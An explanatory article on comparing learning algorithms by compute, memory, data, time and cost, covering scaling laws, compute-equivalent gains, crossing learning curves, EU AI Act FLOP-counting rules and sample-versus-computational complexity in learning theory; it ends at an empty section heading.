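# Comparing learning algorithms by the resources they use and how they scale

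## Why a final score is not enough to compare two learning algorithms

A learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model. It consists of the model's architecture (its internal design), the rule that updates the model during training, the training schedule and the method of choosing settings. Researchers commonly compare two learning algorithms by building a system with each and comparing their scores on a benchmark (a standardised test). Suppose one system gets 90% of the answers right and the other 85%. The higher-scoring system may still have the weaker learning algorithm, because its developers may have given it ten times as much data or computing power, and either could raise the score with the algorithm unchanged.

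*The many faces of deep learning* (Vicente, 2019) gave an early account of what a fair comparison would require. It considered programs that had been labelled "human-level" or "superhuman" after being compared with people on the same task. Vicente named four possible sources of their success: the data (its amount and the richness of the experience), the algorithm (its architecture and its rules for learning and deciding), the computational resources (memory, time and bandwidth), and the hardware (for instance, the physical ability to respond quickly and accurately). A program that beats people at a fast video game may win partly because it reacts faster. Vicente's proposal drew on computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. He argued that researchers should measure the resources each algorithm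 uses, then systematically study how performance changes as they vary the problem's complexity and the resources available. The article is a survey of perspectives and does not include such a study.

Researchers still often fail to count the resources their algorithms use. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of whether large general-purpose models have made specialised ones obsolete, audits the twelve comparisons on which it relies most. Only four of them controlled or reported the compute budget. One of those four found that TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, ran 230 times faster from start to finish than tuned automated systems. But the audit also lists that comparison among four in which one side had an advantage in information or pretraining data that the original study did not fully control or disclose. The twelve studies are not a random sample of the field, because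 they were chosen for their importance to one review, but one would expect such studies to be more careful than most.

Some differences are harder to see than a difference in budget. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, points out that a comparison is unfair, whatever the scores, if the developers of one model searched for its best settings and left the other on its defaults. A model can also rank higher because its training included more material resembling the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tries to correct for this by giving every model some practice first. Comparing the best model from each approach is not enough either. Researchers often train many models, keep the one that does best on a practice set, and use that one for the final test. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores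 Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) concluded that a statistically significant win in such a comparison does not show that the winning approach is better. The significance test concerns two particular models, and another run of either approach could produce a different one.

### From data to loss

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a process in which the model works through examples and makes mistakes, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to improve its performance. Running the finished model on new inputs is called inference, and each run uses computing power. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, a US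 commission, gives the example of "unbelievable" splitting into "un", "believe" and "able". The language model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token, and its developers trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens.

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the model is. Reflection AI set Beam's learning rate to a peak of about 0.00076. Searching for good values is called tuning, and it requires trial runs that also use computing power.

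Training works by reducing an error measure, the loss. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Compute, the amount of calculation, is usually a count of floating-point operations (FLOPs), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the rules for counting them have complications of their own. A learning curve plots performance against the amount of data or training. Researchers draw a similar curve for loss against compute, and over wide ranges it often follows a simple formula. In slightly simplified notation, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write it as

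L(C) = E + a·C^(−γ)

where C is compute and E is a floor that no amount of compute removes (no model can predict ordinary text perfectly). What remains above the floor is the reducible loss, a·C^(−γ). This part is a power law: multiplying the compute by ten always multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor. With γ = 0.1 the factor is about 0.79, so each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly a fifth of the reducible loss. If both axes of the graph are logarithmic, the reducible loss falls along a straight line whose height depends on a and whose steepness depends on γ, the scaling exponent. Researchers fit such laws to training runs at several sizes.

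### Four questions about two curves

Researchers can compare two methods by plotting their curves on one graph, with compute on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis. The most common question is which method has the lower loss at a fixed budget. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes a way to compare numerical optimisation algorithms, pictures this as a vertical cut through the graph. It is the right question for a laboratory with a set allotment of chip time and no prospect of more, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Hansen and colleagues argue that if one method reaches half the error of the other, nobody can say in advance how much harder the smaller error was to reach.

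They prefer the horizontal cut, which fixes a target and compares the resources each method needs to reach it. The result is easy to interpret, such as "ten times faster". But a method may never reach a demanding target within the experiment, which leaves only a lower bound on the resources it needs. The choice of target also determines how hard the problem is.

The horizontal cut underlies the compute-equivalent gain, a measure that Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They compare the performance of a model trained with compute C with and without a new technique, then estimate the compute C′ that ordinary training would need to match the improved result. The gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the ordinary model would need five times the compute to catch up. They studied techniques that developers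 apply after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but the same ratio can compare any new method with an established baseline. Davidson and colleagues note that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, since extra training tends to help across many tasks and a technique may help on only one kind. They also note that the ratio depends on which family of models supplies the baseline. Because they worked from other people's published results, they could often give only a lower bound.

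Reflection AI now uses a version of this ratio to decide what goes into a model. It fits a curve to its baseline's loss at several model sizes and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the baseline would need to match the changed recipe's loss. It then divides that estimate by the compute the changed recipe used. The company treats changes of 5% or less as noise and accepts a modification only if the gain holds reliably across model sizes.

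Someone who has not yet settled on a budget needs to compare the methods across the whole Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on both resource use and performance. If one method performs better at every budget, it supplies the entire frontier and the choice is easy. Otherwise, each method supplies part of it. The same reasoning applies to the compute used to run a model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability over a range of inference compute, because on some benchmarks a score at one fixed budget is close to what the model can achieve with much more compute, while on others it is far below.

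Finally, one can compare how fast the algorithms improve as the budget grows, which depends on the exponent γ of each curve rather than its height. A method can perform worse at every budget tried so far and still have the steeper curve. According to Chen and colleagues, the usual view is that changing the architecture moves a curve up or down without changing its exponent. They try to show exceptions in their own experiments.

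### Two methods whose curves cross

An invented example shows how two methods can scale differently. Suppose the reducible loss is 2·C^(−0.1) for a baseline method A and 4·C^(−0.15) for a new method B, where C is compute. B starts with a higher loss because its coefficient is twice as large, but its loss falls faster because its exponent is larger. Tenfold more compute cuts A's reducible loss by about 21% and B's by about 29%.

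The curves meet where 2·C^(−0.1) = 4·C^(−0.15). Dividing both sides by 2·C^(−0.15) gives C^(0.05) = 2, so C = 2^20, a little over a million units of compute. At that point, both methods have a reducible loss of 0.5.

| Compute spent on each method | Loss of A | Loss of B | Cost of matching B's loss with A | Cost of matching A's loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.42 | about 31 | about 10,200 |
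| 1,048,576 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 | about 31 billion | about 102 million |

A team that tests both methods at 1,000 units finds A well ahead, because A needs only 31 units to reach the loss that B reaches with 1,000. At that scale B is about 32 times less efficient. A team with a billion units finds the reverse: A would need 31 billion units to match B, so B is about 31 times more efficient. Both findings are true, but either would mislead a reader who took it as a general ranking of the methods. A forms the frontier below a million units and B forms it above, although B improves faster with added units at every scale.

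Even at a single budget, the multiplier depends on the convention for choosing the target. The figure of 31 at a billion units follows Davidson and colleagues, who use the new method's result as the target. Chen and colleagues index their multiplier by the baseline's compute, which makes the baseline's result the target. B then needs only about 102 million units to match what A achieves with a billion, so the gain is about 10. For these two methods, B's advantage at a reducible loss of ℓ equals (0.5/ℓ)^(10/3), so halving the target multiplies the advantage by about ten. A compute-equivalent gain is therefore incomplete without its loss target, or at least its budget and convention. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, deal with this by treating the gain as a function of compute, so that any single multiplier is one point on that function.

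The difficulty goes away if the two exponents are equal. If B's reducible loss were 1.8·C^(−0.1), it would be 10% lower than A's at every budget, and A would need (2/1.8)^10, or about 2.9 times, as much compute to reach any given reducible loss. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) uses this property to derive one multiplier for all scales, but it takes the common exponent as a hypothesis. The arithmetic also supports Hansen and colleagues' complaint about vertical cuts, since a 10% difference in loss makes a nearly threefold difference in compute look small.

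A team limited to 1,000 units could still see some evidence of the crossing. B's reducible loss is 1.78 times A's at 10 units and 1.42 times A's at 1,000 units, so a team that tested several budgets would notice the gap closing. But to predict that B will overtake A near a million units, the team has to assume that the power law holds up to budgets a thousand times larger than any it tested.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of two designs: the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token after another, and the transformer, the design behind current language models. To reach a loss target of 3.4 (adjusted for the floor), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a stricter target of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The two curves diverge without crossing over this range, so a test at a single budget would have shown which design was better but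 given the wrong size for its advantage at other budgets.

Crossings are common too, at least among older and smaller methods. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of how performance changes with sample size, cites a study in which the curves crossed in 15 of 36 cases as perhaps its most convincing evidence. In *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?*, Ganguly and Menzies (2026) ran 20 search methods on 106 software-engineering tasks, mostly choosing good configurations for programs, at four budgets between 30 and 200 trial evaluations. On 58% of the tasks, the best method changed at least once as the budget grew. Some of those changes must be near-ties, but by a stricter count, a method chosen at one budget still fell outside the statistically top group at another on up to half the tasks. These methods search through settings rather than train neural networks, so the percentages do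 not carry over to language models.

Crossings also cause problems for people who use small trials to save money. Successive Halving, a common shortcut for choosing among methods, tries all of them on a little data, drops the worse half, gives the rest more data and repeats. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, includes a test of this shortcut on two groups of five methods. Successive Halving almost always picked the best or second-best method in the group whose curves rarely crossed. It was less reliable in the group whose curves crossed often, because a method that would have won with the full data can be dropped early.

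## How compute, memory, data and hardware are counted

The amount of a resource that a training run uses depends on what researchers decide to count, though the comparisons so far plotted it on the horizontal axis as a known number. Two honest counts of the same run can differ by a factor of two or more, and changing the unit can reverse the ranking of two methods.

### Compute

Researchers usually estimate the training compute C of a language model from its number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

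C ≈ 6·P·D

The factor of six comes from matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work. In the forward pass, which turns the input into a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. This takes two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass works out how to reduce the error. For each parameter, it calculates how the loss would change with the parameter and how it would change with the incoming number. The preceding layer uses the second result in its own calculation. Each result takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter per token, which brings the total to six.

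A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. Suppose it is trained on one chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOPs per second. No training run sustains peak speed, and the share it achieves is called its utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and finishes in 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours.

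The FLOP has no formal, universal definition, according to the 2022 survey *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*. Multiplying two lists of n numbers pairwise and summing the products takes n multiplications and n−1 additions, or 2n−1 FLOPs. But some researchers count a multiplication and its addition as a single operation, which gives n, according to *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021). If two methods' FLOPs are counted under different conventions, the comparison can be off by a factor of nearly two.

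The formula also leaves out the operations used by attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones, and these increase with the length of the input. A standard transformer layer of width d (the number of values that represent each token) has about 12d² parameters, which take 24d² operations per token in the forward pass. For an input of n tokens, attention adds about 2dn operations per token on average, which increases the count by a fraction n/(12d). The billion-parameter model might have 20 layers of width 2,048. With inputs of 2,048 tokens, attention adds about 8%. With inputs of 65,536 tokens it adds 267%, so the true count is 3.7 times the estimate.

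The European Commission (2025) recommends the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, but only for models large enough that attention adds negligible compute. The test for "large enough" seems to contain an error, because it compares a twelfth of the input length with the number of parameters, while the derivation calls for comparing it with the model's width. Read literally, the guidelines would permit leaving attention out of the count for a billion-parameter model with inputs of almost 12 billion tokens.

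Another mistake is to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model in P. Such a model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The language model in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report of June 2026, has 962 billion parameters but uses only about 35 billion for any one token, because the router picks 8 of 512 experts. For its main training phase of 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOPs if P counts only the active parameters. Counting all of them gives 1.7 × 10^26, which is 28 times too high.

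The formula leaves out three more sources of computation, which are smaller or harder to see. The first is the optimizer, the rule that uses the results of the backward pass to change the parameters. AdamW, the usual choice, needs only a handful of operations per parameter for each batch of perhaps millions of tokens, so this hardly matters, though for some newer optimizers it does. The second is recomputation. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again during the backward pass. Recomputing everything adds a whole forward pass and raises the factor from six to eight. The third is the failed runs and tuning trials that come before the one successful run the formula describes.

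Definitions of utilisation also vary. Microsoft AI divides the operations its model needs, excluding recomputation, by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. It uses the chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers, although it did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle faster. By this definition, its large runs achieved between 16% and 22% utilisation. At 20%, the example run above would take 167 hours instead of 83.

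In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) compared training times predicted from FLOP counts with estimates based on real hardware. For several Pythia models (a family of open language models), they calculated the predicted time by dividing the training FLOPs by the chips' advertised speed. They then timed training steps on real chips with default settings and extrapolated to the full run. On average, the extrapolated time was six times the predicted time.

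### Memory

Memory often determines whether a run is possible. During training, a chip has to hold the weights (most of the model's parameters), a gradient for each weight (how much, and in which direction, the loss changes when the weight increases slightly), and the values the optimizer stores. Adam and its variant AdamW store two running averages for every weight. In a common setup, the calculations use 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, while the optimizer updates a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights.

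| What training stores | Bytes per parameter | Total for 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 2 GB |
| Precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 4 GB |
| Running average of the gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 4 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 4 GB |
| All of these | 16 | 16 GB |

Running the finished model takes only the first 2 GB, so training needs eight times as much memory before it processes any tokens. The total also depends on precision. Microsoft AI accumulates its gradients in 32 bits, which would raise the total from 16 to 18 bytes per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model has to store every expert, so its memory depends on all its parameters. At 16 bytes each, 962 billion parameters need about 15 terabytes, even though the model uses only as much compute per token as a 35-billion-parameter model.

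The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass produces and the backward pass uses. They grow with the number of layers and the amount of text in a batch, so they can't be counted as a fixed number of bytes per parameter. In Microsoft AI's training, they took up most of the chips' memory.

When generating text, a transformer stores two lists of numbers, the keys and values, for each earlier token in each layer so that it need not compute them again. The size of this cache depends on the architecture. Microsoft AI's model has 78 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers. If each number takes two bytes, a token adds 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per layer. If all 78 layers cached 262,144 tokens, a single conversation would take about 84 GB. The model actually attends to the whole text in only 13 layers and to the last 512 tokens in the others,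 which cuts the cache to about 14 GB. A reader could not infer this difference from the parameter count or the training FLOPs.

Developers can reduce the memory each chip needs by recomputing activations, which takes more FLOPs. They can also split the weights and optimizer data among several chips, or move some of them to the computer's main memory, but both add communication time. Khandelwal and colleagues found that these methods slowed training on a single chip. On several chips, a good combination sometimes cut training time, by as much as 71%, because the freed memory made room for larger batches. Microsoft AI also sped up training of its largest model by moving activations to main memory, which let it return to a way of splitting the model that needed less communication.

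### Data

The D in the formula is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. Two runs with the same D can therefore use the same compute but very different amounts of data. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a language model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, but its developers had only 61 billion distinct ones and went through them 164 times.

An average can also hide repetition. Microsoft AI had 29.2 trillion unique tokens and trained on 30.0 trillion, an average of about one pass through the data. But its model went through the mathematics 5.3 times and the computer code 2.2 times, while it saw only about half of the general web text and 6% of the separate multilingual collection. A method that made one even pass through all the data would have trained on about the same number of tokens but a quite different mix.

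The size of a token depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If one tokenizer averages four bytes of text per token and another three, 20 billion tokens are 80 GB of text with the first and 60 GB with the second. The loss per token also differs, because longer tokens are harder to predict. Researchers can correct for this by converting the loss to bits per byte. They divide the loss per token by the average number of bytes per token, and also by the natural logarithm of 2 if the loss is in natural units. For example, a model with four-byte tokens and a loss of 2.0 in natural units predicts text better than a model with three-byte tokens and a loss of 1.6, because their losses are 0.72 and 0.77 bits per byte. Microsoft AI uses one tokenizer for all its internal comparisons and bits per byte to compare its model with those of other companies.

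In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, the usual unit is the environment step, meaning one action and its result. Programs that learn Atari video games commonly repeat each action for four frames, so a count of 200 million frames represents only 50 million decisions. A program can store its experience and learn from each step many times. This reduces the number of steps it needs but increases compute, which is worthwhile on a physical robot but may not be in a fast simulator.

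The largest omission from many data counts is the data used to pretrain the starting model. A researcher who adapts an existing language model with 1,000 labelled examples can report that the method needs only 1,000 examples, but someone starting from random weights would also need the trillions of tokens used to train the original model. Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one, hides the existing model's training data in the same way. Microsoft AI says it trained without distilling other companies' models or using text that language models had written for training, which makes its token count easier to interpret than most.

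### Time, chips, energy and money

Elapsed time can be reported in several ways. A system that handles a batch of 200 requests in two seconds has a throughput of 100 requests per second and a latency of two seconds. Throughput matters to a company with a long queue of requests, and latency matters to a person waiting for a response. For training, researchers report either the elapsed time or the chip-hours, which are the elapsed time multiplied by the number of chips.

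Chip-hours are comparable only between identical chips. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training the billion-parameter Pythia model would take 8 days on four H100s, which are powerful data-centre chips, and about 108 days on two RTX 3090s, which are desktop graphics cards. The training recipe, and therefore the model's FLOPs, were the same in both cases, but the H100s would use 32 chip-days and the RTX 3090s 216. At 2024 prices, the faster machine cost about $130,000 and the slower one about $4,000.

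The relative speed of two chips depends on the model being trained, so no single factor converts time on one into time on the other. By its specifications, the A100, an older data-centre chip, is 4.4 times as fast as the RTX 3090, a desktop card. For the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, one A100 was about 2.9 times as fast as one RTX 3090. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, eight A100s needed 77 days and eight RTX 3090s needed 1,250 days, about 16 times as long. The RTX 3090 has less than a third of the A100's memory, so large models are slowed by extra communication between chips and with main memory.

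The cost of training in dollars depends on how it is counted as well as on the equipment. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of reserving one from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) observes that the cost of rented chips is proportional to training time. The same survey suggests measuring electricity use, which does not depend on when or where training takes place, unlike the electricity's price or carbon emissions. Electricity use still depends on the chip and the software. If a chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws one kilowatt, the 83-hour run uses 83 kilowatt-hours. At half the utilisation and the same draw, the run would use twice as much.

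### When the measures give different rankings

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that these differences can reverse a comparison. At the time, researchers usually reported a model's efficiency as its number of parameters in language processing and as FLOPs in computer vision. Many assumed that a model that was efficient by one measure would be efficient by the others.

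Dehghani and colleagues compared the ordinary transformer with two variants on the same hardware. The Universal Transformer applies one set of parameters repeatedly, whereas the ordinary transformer has new parameters in each layer. It did well for its number of parameters but poorly for its FLOPs, since reusing a parameter takes as much computation as using a new one. Reuse also saves little memory in training, because the activations of each repetition still have to be stored. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, did poorly for its number of parameters but very well for its FLOPs and speed. A team choosing which design to scale up would have picked a different one depending on which measure it used. In another experiment, on image models, the choice of measure determined whether adding layers or widening the existing ones looked better.

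A low FLOP count also did not guarantee speed. In principle, models in which most weights are zero can skip most of the arithmetic, sometimes reducing it by several orders of magnitude. On the hardware of the time, they sped up much less than that because fetching numbers from memory took longer than multiplying them. *The Framework Tax* (2023) attributes part of the discrepancy between FLOP counts and speed to operations that hardware cannot carry out in parallel.

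Microsoft AI's 2026 report gives an example at the scale of modern language models. The company chose a design that alternates mixture-of-experts layers with dense layers, in which every token uses all the weights, over the more common design with experts in every layer. It trained both at several sizes, from 365 million to 2.6 billion active parameters, as part of the series of models on which it tests every change. It then calculated each alternative's compute-equivalent gain over the baseline in FLOPs, and the same ratio using training time. A result below 1 favours the baseline.

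| Alternative to the alternating design | Gain counted in FLOPs | Gain counted in time | Implied utilisation relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 | about 0.78 |
| Experts in every layer, one of them used by all tokens | 1.03 | 0.82 | about 0.80 |

The last column is the second gain divided by the first. In the more successful variant, the common design is 3% more efficient in FLOPs and 18% less efficient in time. The 3% should not count for much, since Reflection AI treats gains of up to 5% as noise and Microsoft AI itself describes the two designs as close in FLOPs. The result is best read as a tie in FLOPs and a clear loss in time, with the loss arising because the chips ran at only about four fifths of the baseline's utilisation.

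In a study of image generators, the comparison between two optimizers depended on the measure used. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer, on transformers that produce images by gradually removing noise. They trained models of 1.3, 4, 9 and 15 billion parameters for 60,000 steps each on 256 H100s, with the same number of images per step. At the same number of steps, Muon had lower loss than AdamW through the main part of training at all four sizes. Its best score for how closely generated images resemble real ones was 12.9% to 19.1% better.

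AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time, again at all four sizes. Muon still ended with the lower loss, so the preferred optimizer depends on when training has to stop. Muon was slower because of how it updates the weights. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, so each chip can update its own share of the model. Muon updates a whole matrix of weights together, and in this implementation every chip had to collect the full matrix from the others and then repeat the same series of matrix multiplications. This work took 41% to 45% of each step's time, and at the smallest size a Muon step lasted 1.87 times as long as an AdamW step. A count of 6·P·D would have given the same compute estimate for both optimizers.

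### FLOPs or time?

Microsoft AI uses FLOPs for most of its comparisons to be fair to new ideas. Engineers have spent years making the code for established architectures faster, so timing an old design against a new one partly measures that work. Counting FLOPs shows how the designs might compare if both had been optimized equally.

The company's own history supports the argument. When it moved to a version of its model with more and smaller experts, on twice as many chips, utilisation fell from 22% to 16%, then rose to 20% after engineers reworked the code. Timing the new version before the rework would have made it look a fifth slower than it soon became, which is about the size of the shortfall in the table above. Li and colleagues similarly cut Muon's time per step by 16% to 24% by performing the time-consuming update only every third step and reorganising the communication. Its steps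 still took longer than AdamW's, 1.42 times as long at the smallest size.

Time is worth measuring because a method that uses fewer FLOPs may not run faster. Users pay for chip-hours and wait for elapsed hours, so a saving in FLOPs does not help them until the code is good enough to turn it into a saving in time. Even better code cannot remove some delays. If each operation needs the result of the one before, more chips do not help, and a FLOP count does not include the waiting. However, a measured time applies to one combination of chip, software and programming skill, and may not hold for another laboratory.

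Hardware complicates the choice further. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues that some good ideas in early computer science looked like failures for this reason, and that specialised chips make unusual ideas more expensive to pursue. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models. If chip designers optimise for transformers, researchers may neglect models that write by refining a whole passage at once, even if those would be better in the long run. This conjecture is hard to test because nobody has the chips that would have been designed for the losing idea. Dehghani and colleagues describe how such an advantage could grow, because methods that seem to train faster attract more users, who then optimise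 them further.

Hooker's argument weakens any claim that the faster method is the better algorithm, but time is still a valid measure for someone who has to train a model this year on existing chips. It is most useful to report both FLOPs and time, because their ratio gives the relative utilisation. If a method uses fewer FLOPs but takes longer, it is a candidate for engineering work, and the utilisation gap indicates how much that work would have to recover.

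### The European Union's counting rules

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's legal duties depend partly on how much compute was used to train its model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) use training compute above 10^23 FLOPs, together with an ability such as generating language or images, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has further duties. The lower threshold is more than 800 times the training compute of the billion-parameter example.

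The Commission's worked examples show that model size is a poor proxy for training compute. Training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs, which is above the lower threshold. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, more than six times as many, takes only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs because it is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

For the lower threshold, developers count the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the higher one, they generally count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, cumulatively. This includes compute for fine-tuning (later training that adapts the model) and for generating training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to train an earlier model also counts if the developer merges that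 model's weights into the new one or uses them as its starting point.

The list of exclusions is long. Developers need not count:

- recomputation of activations to save memory
- evaluations and safety tests
- failed experiments, and research that helped only by teaching people something
- the training of a larger model that the new one imitates
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning
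- the generation of training data that is publicly available

Developers may calculate the total from the architecture or from the hardware. The guidelines give 6·P·D as the formula for the architecture method. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the utilisation. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, and developers are expected to document their assumptions. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission, discusses the same two methods and the need for a standard one, since compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures.

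These rules suit a regulator who wants a rough indication of what a model might be able to do, but they would be a poor basis for comparing learning algorithms. A tolerance of 30% is far larger than most of the gains developers try to detect. The exclusions also favour certain methods. A small model trained to imitate a large one seems to need little compute because the large one's training is not counted. Failed experiments are not counted either, so an algorithm found after a thousand of them can have the same total as one that worked the first time.

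The guidelines are not legally binding, but they set out how the Commission interprets the Act and will guide its enforcement, according to the web page that accompanies them, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note written after that amendment, still gives 10^23 FLOPs as the current indicative threshold. The thresholds may still change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

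## What theory proves about learning under limited data and time

Learning theorists mostly count two resources. A method's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a given error, and its computational complexity is the number of steps it needs. A method can need few examples but many steps, so ranking methods by sample complexity can give the opposite order from ranking them by computational complexity.

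*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes a puzzle with n switches and a light bulb. Flipping any one of k particular switches always toggles the bulb, and the other switches do nothing. The learner has to find these k switches from examples, each of which gives a random setting of all n switches and whether the bulb is on. Computer scientists call this task learning a parity, because the bulb's state depends on whether an even or odd number of the k switches are on.

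Suppose there are 1,000 switches and 10 of them matter. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten. A wrong set predicts the bulb correctly half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 88 examples, the chance that any wrong set remains is below one in a thousand. A learner that checks every set needs few examples, but at a billion checks per second it could take eight million years.

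The alternative to exhaustive search treats each example as an equation with 1,000 unknowns, one for each switch. An unknown is 1 if its switch matters and 0 if it does not, and the arithmetic only tracks whether sums are even or odd. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, then finds the answer. It needs about 1,010 examples to be almost sure of a unique solution, eleven times as many as exhaustive search uses. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) states that its running time grows as the number of equations times the square of the number of unknowns. Here that comes to about a billion steps, which take seconds.

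### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared naive Bayes and logistic regression, two common methods for sorting items into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Both add up a weight for each feature, such as each word in an email, and check whether the total is positive. Naive Bayes finds its weights by counting how often each feature occurs in each class, treating the features as independent within a class. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to separate the classes in the training data.

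With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes. Ng and Jordan mostly analyse a version of logistic regression that directly minimises the number of classification errors, and this version converges to the best weighted-sum rule. Naive Bayes also produces a weighted-sum rule, so it cannot be more accurate.

However, naive Bayes can approach its own limit much faster. Logistic regression needs on the order of d examples, where d is the number of features, while naive Bayes may need only on the order of log d because it estimates each frequency separately. With m examples of each class, the probability that one estimate is off by more than 0.1 is at most 2e^(−0.02m). There are 2d estimates, so the probability that any of them is off by that much is at most 4d·e^(−0.02m). Keeping this below 5% takes about 450 examples per class for 100 features and about 680,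 or roughly 50% more, for 10,000 features.

Naive Bayes adds up d terms, so small errors in the estimated frequencies could accumulate and produce a wrong classification. The errors are harmless if the correct total is usually far from zero. Ng and Jordan show that this holds if a fixed fraction of the features carry information about the class and the features are not too strongly dependent on one another. If only three words out of ten thousand distinguish spam from other email, their argument for log d does not apply.

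An invented example shows how these rates make the learning curves cross. Let the error of naive Bayes be 0.20 + 0.5·√(ln d / m) and that of logistic regression 0.15 + 0.5·√(d / m), where m is now the total number of examples. These formulas have roughly the shape of the proven bounds. With 100 features and 1,000 examples, naive Bayes has an error of 23% and logistic regression 31%. With 10,000 examples, naive Bayes has an error of 21% and logistic regression 20%. The curves cross at about 6,200 examples with 100 features and at about 940,000 with 10,000 features. A team with half a million examples would therefore prefer logistic regression if it had 100 features and naive Bayes if it had 10,000.

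Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. The curves mostly behaved as expected. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly on datasets so small that the crossing may have required more data than was available. In *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, Xue and Titterington later reported experiments and simulations that cast doubt on how reliably the two regimes appear. This is compatible with the theorems, which show that a crossing can happen under certain conditions but don't guarantee one on a given dataset.

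Naive Bayes learns from few examples because it assumes that features are independent within each class. Ng and Jordan point out that a related method that also estimates how every pair of features varies together needs at least order d examples, so it cannot learn much faster than logistic regression. Where the independence assumption is false, it can raise the limiting error of naive Bayes.

### Why a worse optimizer can be a better learner

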